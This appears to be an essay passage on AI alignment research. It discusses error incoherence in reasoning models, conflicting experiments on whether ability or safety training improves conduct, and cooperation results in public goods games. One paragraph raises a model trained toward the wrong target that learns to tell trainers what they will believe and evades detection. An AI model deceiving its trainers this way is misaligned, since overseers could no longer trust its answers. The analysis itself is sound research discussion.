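Suppose the right answer to a question is 10, and we put the question to three models many times.

| Model's answers | Average | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Share due to variance |
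|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 14 | 14 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 0% |
| Half 6, half 14 | 10 | 0 | 16 | 16 | 100% |
| Half 10, half 14 | 12 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 50% |

The first two models are equally wrong, but only the first errs in a consistent direction, as a machine with the wrong goal would. Hägele and colleagues call the measure in the last column "error-incoherence".

Researchers measured how incoherent errors were in models including Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the more incoherent its errors were. Even among answers to the same question, those with longer reasoning were less consistent, although they were about as accurate. The pattern therefore wasn't only due to hard questions needing more thought.

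Model size had a mixed effect. In the Qwen3 family, larger models made more coherent errors than smaller ones on easy questions, but equally or slightly less coherent errors on the hardest questions. The researchers also trained small models to imitate an optimiser, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. As these models grew, bias fell faster than variance, meaning that they learned where to go sooner than they learned to get there reliably.

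Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. If so, we should be careful about applying arguments about optimisers to language models, which may not be optimisers in the sense those arguments require.

Incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, though, so it can rise even as the model becomes more reliable. Suppose a small model has a total error of 100, of which 20 is variance, and a large one has a total error of 20, of which 10 is variance. Incoherence rises from 20% to 50%, but a user would be better off with the large model because it has half the variance and a fifth of the total error.

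The researchers also knew the right answers to the tasks, and they believe that developers had not trained the models towards the wrong target on them. They warn that if developers did reward the wrong thing, consistent errors could come to dominate as models improved, because a more capable model would learn the wrong target more exactly. We can therefore learn little from the experiments about a model that has learned to say whatever its trainers will believe. It might do so very consistently, and the trainers would score its answers as correct.

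Incoherence is no substitute for good character, because an incoherent system can do harm without aiming to, just as a driver who swerves at random can hit a pedestrian without wanting to.

### Separating ability from training

To find out whether ability itself improves conduct, researchers would need to vary ability while keeping the training the same. They could train models of several sizes on the same text and teach them to follow instructions. They would then make two copies of each model, give one copy a fixed course of safety training, and test every copy for honesty, calibration and cooperation. The possible explanations predict different results on these tests.

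| What improves conduct | Larger models compared with smaller ones, without safety training | Larger models compared with smaller ones, with the same safety training |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Better | Better |
| Safety training, equally at every size | No difference | No difference |
| Safety training, which abler models learn from more easily | No difference | Better |

Studies of commercial models provide evidence about the last column at most, since nearly all of these models have had some safety training. So even Takemoto's result, which is the most favourable to the idea that ability brings morality, fits both the first row and the third. In the first row, a capable model would behave well whoever made it, whereas in the third it would be very good at learning what it was taught, presumably bad behaviour as readily as good.

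Takemoto says such controlled experiments are impractical at the scale of today's models. Smaller versions would be cheaper but might miss effects that appear only in very capable systems. Researchers would also have to keep moral lessons out of the instruction training, which is difficult because teaching a model to be helpful already teaches it something about how to treat people.

An easier approach is to give one model more time to think. This usually makes it better at hard problems, and because the model is the same, differences in training can't explain any change in conduct. Several of the experiments did this, and their results conflict. Yuan and colleagues found that models recommended honesty more often after reasoning. Li and Shirado found that GPT-4o's cooperation in the public goods game fell from 96% to 33% when it worked through 15 steps first. The o3-mini model contributed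 more on average when it thought harder, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet cooperated almost as often with extended thinking as without it. More thinking time improves only one kind of ability, and a model with far greater knowledge might behave differently. But if greater ability strongly favoured either good conduct or selfishness, these experiments should agree on the direction.
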